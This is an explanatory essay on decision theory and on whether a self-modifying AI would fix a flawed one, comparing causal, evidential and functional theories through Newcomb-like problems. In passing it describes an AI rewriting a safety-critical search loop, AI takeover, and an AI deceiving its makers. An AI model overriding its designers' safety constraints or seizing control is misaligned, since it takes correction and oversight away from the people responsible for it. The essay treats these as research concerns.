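# Whether a self-modifying AI would correct a flawed decision theory

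## Decision theories and the problems that divide them

A decision theory is a rule for determining which of an agent's options is best, given the agent's beliefs and preferences. Suppose engineers build an AI that can rewrite its own program, but give it a flawed decision theory. Whether the AI would repair the theory itself depends on what the rival theories are and on what counts as a flaw, a question philosophers have argued about since 1969.

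### Three rules for choosing

The theories in this debate all tell an agent to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. The theories disagree about which probabilities to use. To evaluate an option, an agent has to imagine a world in which it takes that option, and the theories differ on what else in that world should change along with the act.

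Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks each option by what it would cause, holding fixed everything the agent cannot physically affect. Soares (2014), in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, describes this as a step-by-step procedure. The agent represents the world as a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. For each possible act, it replaces the node for its action with a constant, recomputes everything downstream and reads off the payoff. In his example, a fortune teller's palm readings accurately track people's destinies. Someone who noticed only the correlation might pay a surgeon for a luckier palm. A CDT agent would not, because it sees that surgery would change the reading without changing the destiny.

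Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks each option by how good the agent expects the outcome to be, given the news that it took that option. It needs only conditional probabilities, not a graph of causes. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) summarize how EDT differs from causal decision theory (CDT) by saying that a CDT agent picks the act with the best causal effect, while an EDT agent picks the act with the best news value.

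Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories that includes functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory. An LDT agent chooses as if it set the output of its algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare the agent and its copies to pocket calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. On this view, an agent that sees its decision as the result of a computation should expect every faithful copy or model of itself to reach the same result.

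With U for utility and A for the act, an EDT agent maximises E[U | A = a] and a CDT agent maximises E[U | do(A = a)]. The "do" marks an intervention that cuts the act off from its own causes and sets it to a, so that only its effects follow. An FDT agent maximises E[U | do(F = a)], where F is the output of its decision function, so anything that depends on F changes too, including other people's predictions of it. The FDT formula requires reasoning about logically impossible worlds, such as one in which the function returns "defect" on an input for which it in fact returns "cooperate". Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, which Yudkowsky and Soares call the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

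The three rules agree on most everyday choices, because an act usually correlates only with things it causes. They can disagree when there is a predictor, someone who acts on a forecast of the agent's choice, for instance after reading its source code. A choice whose payoff depends on a prediction or copy of the agent's decision is called a Newcomb-like problem, after the example that started the argument.

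### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor examined the agent earlier and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to one-box. Her predictions are right 99% of the time, and nothing the agent does now can change what the boxes contain.

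An EDT agent works out what it should expect on learning that it made each choice:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

It takes one box, and it usually leaves a millionaire.

A CDT agent starts from the probability p that the opaque box is already full. Its choice has no effect on p, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Two-boxing is the dominant option because it pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty, so the agent takes both boxes without needing to know p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that Nozick built the example to produce this clash. The predictor could follow the same reasoning in advance, so the agent usually finds the opaque box empty and gets $1,000.

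An FDT agent calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, but reasons differently. To evaluate one-boxing, it supposes that its decision function returns "one box" and that the predictor's model of that function does too.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a single round between two identical deterministic programs that each know the other is identical. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is its copy's.

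| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The CDT agent again begins with a fixed probability p, this time that its copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p. Defecting is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is worth one point more for every value of p, so the agent defects. Its copy runs the same code and defects too, so each gets 1 point, when each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

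The CDT agent's arguable mistake is using the same p in both sums. The copies are in separate rooms and neither choice causes the other, so the agent imagines changing its own act while the copy's stays fixed. But two identical deterministic programs cannot do different things in the same situation. The CDT agent's sums therefore include payoffs, 3 and 0, from outcomes that will never happen. An EDT agent reasons that if it cooperates, its copy has too, so it compares 2 with 1. An LDT agent makes the same comparison because it sees itself as choosing the output of the algorithm they share. The EDT and LDT agents both cooperate purely out of self-interest.

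If the other player is a stranger whose choice has no connection with the agent's, p really is the same in both sums, and an agent following any of the three theories defects. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the dilemma against a twin has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's move corresponding to whether the million is in the box.

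### Where evidential and logical theories part

EDT and LDT give the same answer in both problems. The usual case for telling them apart is the smoking lesion, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time; people without it get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. A straightforward EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it will get cancer. CDT and FDT agents smoke. The FDT agent doesn't treat the lesion like a predictor because a lesion contains no model of anyone's decision.

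Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". They argue that a person with the lesion already feels the craving, which is evidence of the lesion, so deciding to smoke gives no further evidence of it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a version of EDT built on this defence also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, and so loses what many people liked about EDT.

The theories also recommend different choices when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. If both boxes are full, CDT and EDT agents take both, while an FDT agent leaves the $1,000. Agents disposed to take both will almost never see a full second box, which is why the FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even though doing so looks perverse. The FDT agent is "updateless", meaning that it follows the policy that looked best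 before it made its observations.

### Is two-boxing a mistake?

Philosophers disagree about whether CDT is flawed. Soares and Fallenstein reject it but acknowledge that it is the standard theory in academic work. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, published as PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31% favoured taking one, and roughly 31% gave another answer. Specialists in decision theory favour two boxes by a much wider margin.

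Two-boxers know that one-boxers tend to be richer, an objection known in the literature as "Why ain'cha rich?" They reply that the predictor handed out the prizes before anyone chose, and gave them to people with an irrational disposition. In their view, a two-boxer who finds $1,000 could never have had the million, and a one-boxer who finds the million could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Nozick imagined a friend who can see inside the opaque box and would advise taking both, whatever it held.

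Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a problem can reward a bad rule. A predictor might pay only agents that always choose the alphabetically first option, but nobody would adopt alphabetical decision theory for that reason. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she responds only to which boxes the agent will take, not to how it decides. Any agent that predictably takes one box gets the million. Saying she rewards irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the question at issue.

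They also question the comparison between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, which two-boxers rely on heavily. A CDT agent offered the chance to bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor makes her forecast would accept, but it would refuse to bind itself to not smoking, even before any cancer develops. The two problems therefore differ by CDT's own standards. This weakens the analogy, but a two-boxer can accept the difference, because binding oneself before the forecast helps cause the million to be in the box, and nothing done after the forecast can.

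The statistician Radford Neal gives the most detailed recent defence of two-boxing in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He thinks the debate has stalled because people argue about godlike predictors without asking how the prediction works. He instead imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet and perhaps in how they tend to approach puzzles like this one. Someone with access to church membership lists or library records might predict the townspeople's choices with 80% accuracy. Neal argues that various common causes link choice and prediction here, much as in the lesion case, so one should take both boxes just as one should smoke.

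He describes an impersonal version to strengthen the intuition. The predictor makes one forecast for everybody and fills every opaque box if most people in the population would one-box. A participant who thinks she is typical will treat her own choice as evidence about the majority, so EDT still seems to recommend one box. But everyone finds the same amount in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against two-boxing has no force in this version.

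This is a good argument about townspeople, but it carries less weight where the predictor can model the agent's actual reasoning, a case Neal treats separately. He argues that if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts in detail, she cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely and wants the real person to do well. If she is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million. The expected causal gain from one-boxing is then ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, so a CDT agent takes one box. This result assumes that a good enough simulation of a person has experiences like hers, which is contested, and that the simulation cares about someone else's winnings. An LDT agent makes the same choice without either assumption.

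Even two-boxers disagree about why taking both boxes is right. Spencer and Wells argue in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that the causal dominance principle behind the standard argument is false. They give counterexamples, then offer a different argument for taking both boxes.

### Why predictors matter for software

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who has written at length on EDT, called Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. Neal quotes the remark to dispute it. It is at least nearly true for people, but programs are in a different position. MacDermott and colleagues point out that other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code or its weights (the learned numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour), and they expect AI systems to meet such situations often. Neal agrees that a digital participant would be easy to predict. Someone could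 copy its state, run the copy on a faster machine with the same artificial surroundings, and get the answer before the original began to deliberate. A live video feed from the outside world would prevent this, since the copy would no longer receive the same input. Neal adds that the right choice for an AI might differ from the right choice for a human.

The prediction doesn't have to be perfect either. With Newcomb's usual prizes, EDT favours one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. The threshold is this low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. If it were only ten times as large, the threshold would be 55%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the payoffs are closer together, and an EDT agent cooperates only if the other player matches its move more than 75% of the time.

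Soares and Fallenstein give an example that meets this requirement. An AI plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own programmers, who understand it well enough to predict its move with 90% accuracy. If the programmers make the same move they predict the AI will make, the AI's average payoff is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for defecting. A CDT agent still defects, because it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, where p is the probability it assigns to the programmers cooperating.

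Neal points out that these thresholds apply only if the predictor's accuracy holds for this particular agent, given everything it knows about itself. A predictor who is right about 90% of people may be useless at predicting unusual people, so an agent with good reason to think it is unusual can discount her record. A program would find this harder to justify when the predictor has its code.

### Choosing a successor

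Self-modification here means an agent's choice of the program that will make its decisions from then on, whether the agent edits its own code or builds a successor and hands over control. Soares and Fallenstein, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, note that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem. The options are programs, and the agent ranks them with the decision theory it already has. A CDT agent considers what installing each program would cause. An EDT agent considers what installing each program would be evidence of. An LDT agent considers what would follow if its algorithm selected that program wherever anyone runs or models the algorithm. The agent therefore has to use its current theory to look for any errors in that theory.

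A decision theory is reflectively stable if it recommends itself when an agent uses it to choose which theory to run. Soares and Fallenstein call a theory that fails this test "unstable under reflection". A CDT agent that expects to meet a predictor will want to replace CDT, and the procedure it would choose is called "son-of-CDT". If the agent never expects to meet a predictor, it has no such reason to change.

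A stable decision theory can still be a bad one. A rule that always ranked "leave everything as it is" above every other option would be stable and nearly useless. There is more disagreement about whether instability counts against a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think it does, because they expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that CDT tells agents to abandon it for future problems but do not consider this a defect. They think a rational agent can have good reason to turn itself into one that will later choose irrationally.

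## The case that the AI would fix the flaw itself

In its early years, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) expected superintelligence to grow out of a "seed AI", a modest program that would rewrite itself and then use its improved abilities to rewrite itself again. Most of its original parts would be flawed, and the AI would replace them as it went. Yet the institute's researchers thought people had to solve decision theory first. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, did not understand why this one part had to be right from the start. The researchers had worked out that some decision theories leave an agent open to exploitation, or unable to cooperate with distant superintelligences. A seed AI could presumably work out the same things and change its theory.

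A handful of people found the problem with CDT in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, and it can be explained in a paragraph. It would be odd if a mind far more capable than theirs never noticed it.

### The argument from self-improvement

Soares and Fallenstein set out the argument before rejecting its conclusion. It begins with Skyrms's 1982 point that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision. The agent can therefore evaluate "install program X" in the same way as "buy these shares", without a separate ability to criticize itself.

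In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro claimed that intelligent systems generally have an incentive to improve the way they make decisions. An AI that runs a railway and an AI that proves theorems would both achieve more of their goals by making better choices. If such an AI foresees a situation in which its current decision rule will lose money, it can forecast what it would earn under another rule and switch if that rule does better.

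The AI only has to predict how much each program would earn. It doesn't have to be persuaded of anything philosophical, and could go on believing that two-boxing is the rational choice for anyone standing in front of the boxes.

Much of the position's appeal is that the AI and its designers would both have a reason to fix a bad decision theory, since it makes the AI worse at getting what it already wants. The same argument would not apply to an AI with the wrong goals. Such an AI would judge any proposed new goal by its old one, and by that standard the change would nearly always look like a loss.

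### Newcomb's problem with advance notice

At 7am a CDT agent learns that a predictor will scan its code at noon, fill Newcomb's two boxes according to what she finds, and offer them to the agent at 1pm. Suppose for simplicity that she is never wrong. The agent can edit its code at 7am.

The agent applies the usual CDT procedure to the choice of which program to install now. It reasons that the installed program will determine its choice at 1pm and will also affect what the scan reveals, and therefore the prediction and the contents of the opaque box. If the agent installs a program that takes one box, the predictor sees this at noon and puts in the million, so the agent gets $1,000,000. If the agent keeps CDT, the predictor sees a two-boxer and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. The agent therefore replaces CDT with the program that takes one box.

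At 7am, the agent's actions still affect the probability that the box will be full, though by 1pm it would be too late. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value is $990,000 if the agent rewrites itself and $11,000 if it doesn't, the same figures an EDT agent arrives at in front of the boxes. Before the scan, the act that would be good news also causes the good result, so CDT and EDT recommend the same choice.

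Soares and Fallenstein describe a self-modifying CDT agent that is about to be copied and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. If it leaves itself alone, both will defect and the agent will get 1 point. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy will inherit the change, both will cooperate and the agent will get 2, so an agent following CDT would choose to stop using it.

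They also give a case with higher stakes. An AI has made a fortune on the stock market, and a researcher who can predict it perfectly steals its source code. He has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day. He is cautious and will release the virus only if he is sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher predicts this and releases it. But a CDT agent that expects the theft will commit beforehand to refusing, and would even pay for the chance to do so. The researcher then sees from the code that the AI will not pay, so he has no reason to release the virus.

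Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online guide that argues for LDT, explains that the agent wouldn't need a separate patch for every trap of this sort. The agent can install a general rule that takes account of how others will predict it, though only when they use information gathered after the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein point out that making CDT updateless is enough for the virus case, since the agent would then refuse to pay even if the virus had already been released.

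EDT agents can also benefit from self-modification. Arbital discusses Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which someone is dying of thirst in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers a lift in return for a promise to pay $1,000 on arrival. A traveller who follows CDT or EDT would not pay once safely in town, and the driver can tell, so he leaves without the traveller. An AI that followed either theory, valued its survival at $1,000,000 and could edit itself before the driver judged it would make itself into an agent that pays.

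### A theory that recommends its own replacement

Soares and Fallenstein note that philosophers also call CDT "not self-recommending", meaning that it is unstable under reflection. In the 7am example, the agent is choosing between programs that a predictor will read, and it applies CDT correctly when it ranks CDT below a program that takes one box.

Burgess is one of the philosophers who see nothing wrong with this. *The Newcomb Problem* (Burgess 2004) divides Newcomb's problem into two stages, before and after the predictor obtains her information. In the first stage, a person can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and should commit to taking one box. In the second, the rational choice is to take both. Both recommendations rest on causal reasoning.

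A CDT agent in the earlier stage would pay to commit itself. If the predictor never errs, the agent should be willing to pay up to $999,000, the difference between the two outcomes. In Arbital's example, it pays $100 for an armed assistant who will threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. After the predictor has gone, the agent would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away, even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. Self-modification would end this conflict, because the program running at 1pm would no longer be a CDT agent and would not try to escape the commitment.

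Joyce, who like Burgess sees no defect in CDT here, gives the example of a character named Rachel in a passage that Arbital quotes. Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and is asked whether she wishes she were the type who refuses it. Joyce says she should admit that she does, because the refusing type gets offered better options. She still thinks that taking the money was right for someone of her type. Rachel can't act on her wish, but a program that can rewrite its own code and has a few hours' notice can make itself the refusing type.

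*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two understandings of what it means for an agent to bind itself. On one, the agent has unusual willpower and always carries out its plans. This doesn't help a CDT agent, because an agent that carried out a plan contrary to CDT would no longer be following CDT. On the other, the agent has extra options, each of which fixes its later choices in advance and leads directly to the outcome those choices would have produced. Self-modification provides such options. A CDT agent cannot get the million just by resolving at 7am to take one box, since at 1pm it would reconsider and take both. It has to change the decision procedure it will use at 1pm.

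Extra options of this kind can help even when there is no predictor. Meacham recounts a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve at ever shorter intervals over two minutes. Eve values the whole apple at 1 unit of utility. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. At each offer she reasons that her answer won't affect the others. If she accepts infinitely many other pieces, refusing this one won't save her, and if she accepts only finitely many, one more does no harm. She therefore takes every piece and ends up with −9 units. If she could bind herself at the start to accept the first ten pieces and refuse the rest, she would have 99.9% of the apple and stay in Eden.

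Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that standard decision theory is not to blame for the disaster, because it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham calls the general form of this claim the Binding Principle and argues against it. They disagree about how to judge a decision theory, but the case for leaving the repair to the AI doesn't depend on who is right. It depends only on the observation that an agent able to bind itself in time avoids the bad outcome.

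Abram Demski, who has worked on the mathematics of agents that trust their successors, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that instability counts against a decision theory. He writes in *Understanding Trust* that a theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. But someone who expects the AI to repair itself can welcome this inconsistency, because CDT at least tells the agent to replace it, whereas an agent would permanently keep a flawed theory that recommended itself.

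### Would a causal decision theorist be good enough?

Researchers who want to settle decision theory in advance often accept that an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) would abandon it. Soares opens *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* by saying that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would modify itself to stop using it "in short order". Arbital reports the joke that no sufficiently advanced AI would keep such a theory for more than half a second. Soares and Arbital's writers both criticise CDT and favour further work on decision theory, so they have no motive to exaggerate how easily an AI would abandon it. However, they do not claim that the theory the AI adopts instead would be satisfactory.

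In a 2018 discussion with Yudkowsky and others, AI safety researcher Michael Cohen said there was a more than 99% chance that building an aligned superintelligent causal decision theorist would lead to an "existential win", roughly a future in which humanity comes safely through the arrival of superintelligence. ("Aligned" means that the AI is trying to do what its makers want.) He knew the agent would soon stop being a causal decision theorist, but he trusted its replacement because the original agent would have chosen to hand over power to it. Yudkowsky disagreed because he thought the replacement would still be open to exploitation.

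Cohen said he shared MIRI's outlook on almost every other question, and his claim was meant to affect what its researchers worked on. He wanted to move effort from decision theory to three problems that he would be surprised to see anyone build an aligned AI without understanding:

- ontology identification, which is finding the things people care about within the AI's own model of the world
- naturalized induction, which is how an agent should form beliefs about a world that it is physically part of
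- generalizable environmental goals, which is how to give an AI goals about the world itself and not just about its sensor readings

The choice makes sense for the first and last of these, because both concern what the AI is aiming at, and an AI aiming at the wrong thing has no motive to correct the mistake. Naturalized induction fits less well. An AI would seem to have as much reason to improve how it forms beliefs as how it makes choices, so someone who trusts it to repair its decision theory needs a further argument for not trusting it to repair its induction. The 99% figure is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, but the point about priorities doesn't need so high a number. If self-repair is merely likely, an hour of work on decision theory does less good than an hour on an equally tractable problem that the AI would leave unsolved.

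### What the argument assumes

All these successes depend on advance warning. The agent learned about the noon scan at 7am, and the stock-trading AI expected the theft before it happened. Even a general suspicion that predictors exist is enough to justify a general rule. But the warning has to reach the agent before the predictor collects her information, because under CDT, rewriting is worthwhile only if it can cause a different prediction.

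The agent must also be free to modify itself and able to judge the result. Developers might well forbid self-modification for safety reasons, and an AI that obeyed them would keep its original theory. *Why Reflective Stability is Important*, a short online essay, illustrates the risk with a program whose safety proof relies on a search loop running exactly 100 times. The AI might rewrite the loop to run longer because longer searches give better results. The essay assumes that an AI with a bad decision theory would replace it immediately, but a commenter objects that some bad theories would lead the AI to conclude, wrongly, that they are the best available. An agent using CDT evaluates the theory correctly in the 7am case, but this doesn't show that an agent would do so with every flawed theory an engineer might install.

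Finally, the AI needs enough time to fix the flaw. Cohen imagined an AI with practically unlimited computing power and no rivals yet, which could finish its repairs before any dangerous adversary existed. An AI that improved gradually in a world that already contained capable predictors might meet one before it was clever enough to foresee the problem.

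## The case for settling decision theory first

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind the opposite view, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Then called the Singularity Institute, it aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI's account of its own history, Yudkowsky then looked into the question and decided he had been completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what it called the Friendly AI problem, now better known as alignment. That experience probably made its researchers slower to assume that a clever AI would fix any particular flaw by itself.

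From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly built communities of people concerned with existential risk. In 2013 it made "Agent Foundations" its main work, mathematical research that included decision theory and studied how an ideal agent would form beliefs and make choices.

### What people could leave to the machines

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the research programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They expected AI systems to do much of the later work on AI, so they looked for problems that people could not safely hand over. They left out computer vision because an automated engineer could improve a vision system even if its own vision was poor, and most AIs would have reason to improve their vision. One problem that qualified was designing an AI that tolerates its makers' mistakes, since nobody should entrust that job to an AI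 with an incentive to deceive them.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that delegating a task safely requires knowing what the task is. People could ask an AI for better approximations to Bayesian inference because probability theory already tells them what it should approximate. Without probability theory, they could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would struggle to judge the answer. Soares and Fallenstein think decision theory is still where reasoning under uncertainty was before probability theory. They would require solving in advance only the parts needed to build a minimal AI whose later research people could trust.

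They also doubt that testing could replace theory. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution. A superintelligent AI would meet situations that its programmers had neither tested nor imagined, so the programmers would need some reason other than test results to expect it to make good decisions in those situations.

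In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein reply to the argument from self-improvement that an agent has an incentive to get better at hitting its current "optimization target", but not to change the target. The target consists of the agent's preferences and its method for working out what would happen if it acted differently, so two agents that both want money can have different targets if their methods differ.

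A mathematical version of this point treats choosing as a search. Let f(a) be how good the world would be if the AI took action a. The AI looks for an action that makes f(a) large. Decision theory supplies the meaning of "if the AI took action a", and so determines which function the AI is searching. In Newcomb's problem, with probability p that the opaque box is full, the two candidates are:

| | f(one box) | f(two boxes) |
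|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| **LDT** | $990,000 | $11,000 |

More computing power helps an AI find the maximum of its function, but a CDT agent with unlimited computing power still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein accept that the agent would replace CDT if it had warning, as in the 7am example. But they point out that it would also use CDT to evaluate the candidate replacements, and they prove that the replacement it picks keeps part of the flaw.

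Soares and Fallenstein consider a fallback in case decision theory proves too hard for people to finish in time. The AI could work out which theory its makers would have chosen if they had longer to think. But its makers would have to trust it to make that decision well using whatever theory it started with, and Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that the present understanding of decision theory is good enough even for this.

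### A wrong theory as a catastrophe

People had different reasons for wanting to settle decision theory first. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, summarized the strongest form of the early view of Yudkowsky and his circle, which was that people had to solve decision theory fully before building advanced AI. They worried that an AI with the wrong theory might give in to threats from agents it could never meet, lose out in commitment races (where each side gains by binding itself first), or fail to cooperate with other AIs. Humanity would bear the losses if the AI were acting on its behalf.

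One of Soares and Fallenstein's examples shows how an agent using EDT could lose a fortune this way. An AI with large investments thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. He sends a message asking for $100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The message explains this rule. An EDT agent that receives it reasons that paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, so it would lose $100 million, while refusing would be evidence of a scandal, so it would lose $150 million. It pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

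An agent that pays loses $100 million whenever there is no scandal and $150 million whenever there is one:

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

An agent that refuses loses money only if the scandal is real, so its average loss is 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. Using EDT therefore costs the AI $99.6 million on average.

But an EDT agent that knew of the scheme in advance could make the same calculation and rewrite itself to refuse. The trouble supports the claim of catastrophe only if it comes before the AI has repaired itself or exploits something that the repair leaves in place. The claim that people must solve decision theory *fully* also goes further than anything in the institute's 2014 agenda, which called only for enough theory to build a first trustworthy system. Dai was paraphrasing other people's views from years earlier, so his wording may be stronger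 than theirs.

### More than one place to stop

One reason Yudkowsky has given, which doesn't mention catastrophe, is that decision theory has multiple "fixpoints". A theory is a fixed point, or reflectively stable, if an agent following it would keep it when modifying itself. If there were only one such theory and every AI ended up with it, the designers' choice of starting theory would matter only until the AI got there. Yudkowsky thinks that FDT is one fixed point but that CDT leads to another, son-of-CDT, which he calls a weirder system.

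The square-root key on a calculator behaves in a similar way. Pressing it repeatedly moves any positive number toward 1 but leaves 0 unchanged. If AIs that begin with CDT are like the zero, further self-improvement won't bring them to FDT.

Yudkowsky compares this with an AI's goals, which self-improvement would not correct either. He thinks self-improvement may also fail to produce some of what people want from a decision theory. The comparison is only partly accurate, because a CDT agent abandons much of the behaviour that its critics dislike, whereas an AI with a bad goal would normally try to preserve the whole goal. Two stable theories can also disagree only about problems that no AI will ever face. But if several theories are stable, stability can't be what makes one of them correct, and someone has to choose among them on other grounds.

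### Removing confusion

Rob Bensinger of MIRI was troubled that CDT and EDT, the two standard accounts of rational choice, both recommend strange and inconsistent behaviour. He took this as a sign of large gaps in people's understanding of how decision-making works. He rejects the idea that MIRI wanted to install a particular decision theory, and writes that the main worry was never that someone would mistakenly think CDT correct and build it into an AI. He would be content if correct reasoning arose in an AI incidentally, as long as the AI was safe.

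He draws an analogy with probability theory. Someone might build a machine that reasons about probabilities without knowing the theory, just as evolution produced humans without it. But the builder would be "flying blind", unable to predict which designs would work or trace a failure to its cause. Soares makes a similar comparison with rocketry. Knowing the law of gravity makes it much easier to design a rocket, even though the design work is nothing like discovering the law.

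The agenda takes an older example from chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, could not be a machine. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches a tree of possible moves and replies. No computer could search the whole tree, but with his description, programmers knew what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of ideal decision-making.

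Even a team that was happy with CDT would have to finish specifying it. CDT treats the agent's action as a single node in a causal graph, but a real AI is made of transistors and may run on several machines. Some choices take more computation than others and might overheat the hardware, which a graph that leaves out the transistors may miss. Soares and Fallenstein note that nobody has specified how to draw the graph in such cases.

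Bensinger's reason holds even if the AI would repair itself perfectly, because its designers would still not understand what they had built or how to check the repair. But the reason is less urgent, since it makes decision theory one of several subjects that would help designers and gives no grounds to expect disaster if they don't finish it.

### One step more sophisticated

Yudkowsky did not think the first powerful AI had to use LDT. In his 2018 exchange with Cohen, he said that such an AI should have the limited task of stopping the next, unaligned AI, built perhaps three months later, from destroying the world. He thought CDT could plausibly be good enough for that, provided the AI thought only about things close to it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and could not freely modify itself. He considered CDT unsuitable for more ambitious projects,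 such as having an AI determine and do what humanity would want on reflection.

Yudkowsky still thought the AI's builders should understand LDT first. He started from the programming maxim that if you write the most sophisticated program you are clever enough to write, you aren't clever enough to debug it. He concluded that builders should understand the theory one step more sophisticated than the one they use. For example, a programmer might sensibly choose mergesort over quicksort because it is simpler and easier to debug. Yudkowsky would trust that choice much more from someone who understood quicksort than from someone who could understand nothing more complex than mergesort.

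The builders of an AI that uses CDT could use LDT, the more sophisticated theory, to work out which kinds of thinking to prevent. A team that had never studied predictors would have little reason to stop its AI from reasoning about distant or improbable agents, and might later remove any such restriction to improve performance. The argument requires only enough understanding to know where CDT goes wrong, not a finished version of LDT. This makes the argument easier to accept than the demand for a complete solution, but it's unclear how much more research it justifies.

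Cohen relied on a CDT agent that could repair itself because it was free to rewrite itself without limit. Yudkowsky would permit CDT only in an AI without that freedom, so that AI could not make the repair and would depend on its builders having foreseen the problem.

### Is this the wrong danger to worry about?

Dai's summary surprised one reader, who thought preventing an AI takeover was a far higher priority. The reader considered extortion by another superintelligence an exotic way for things to go wrong, and thought a self-modifying AI might well solve the problem before anyone extorted it.

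This is a strong objection to the claim of catastrophe. If an AI has already seized power from its makers, they have lost whether or not it bargains well afterwards. The institute replies that work on decision theory also bears on the more familiar danger. The 2014 agenda warns that causal reasoning may be good enough to produce a superintelligent system, yet lead it to act badly even if it is otherwise aligned. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that some people see decision theory as general AI research, and that progress on it might make powerful AI easier to build. They expect it to help much more with making such AI safe, but do not estimate either effect.

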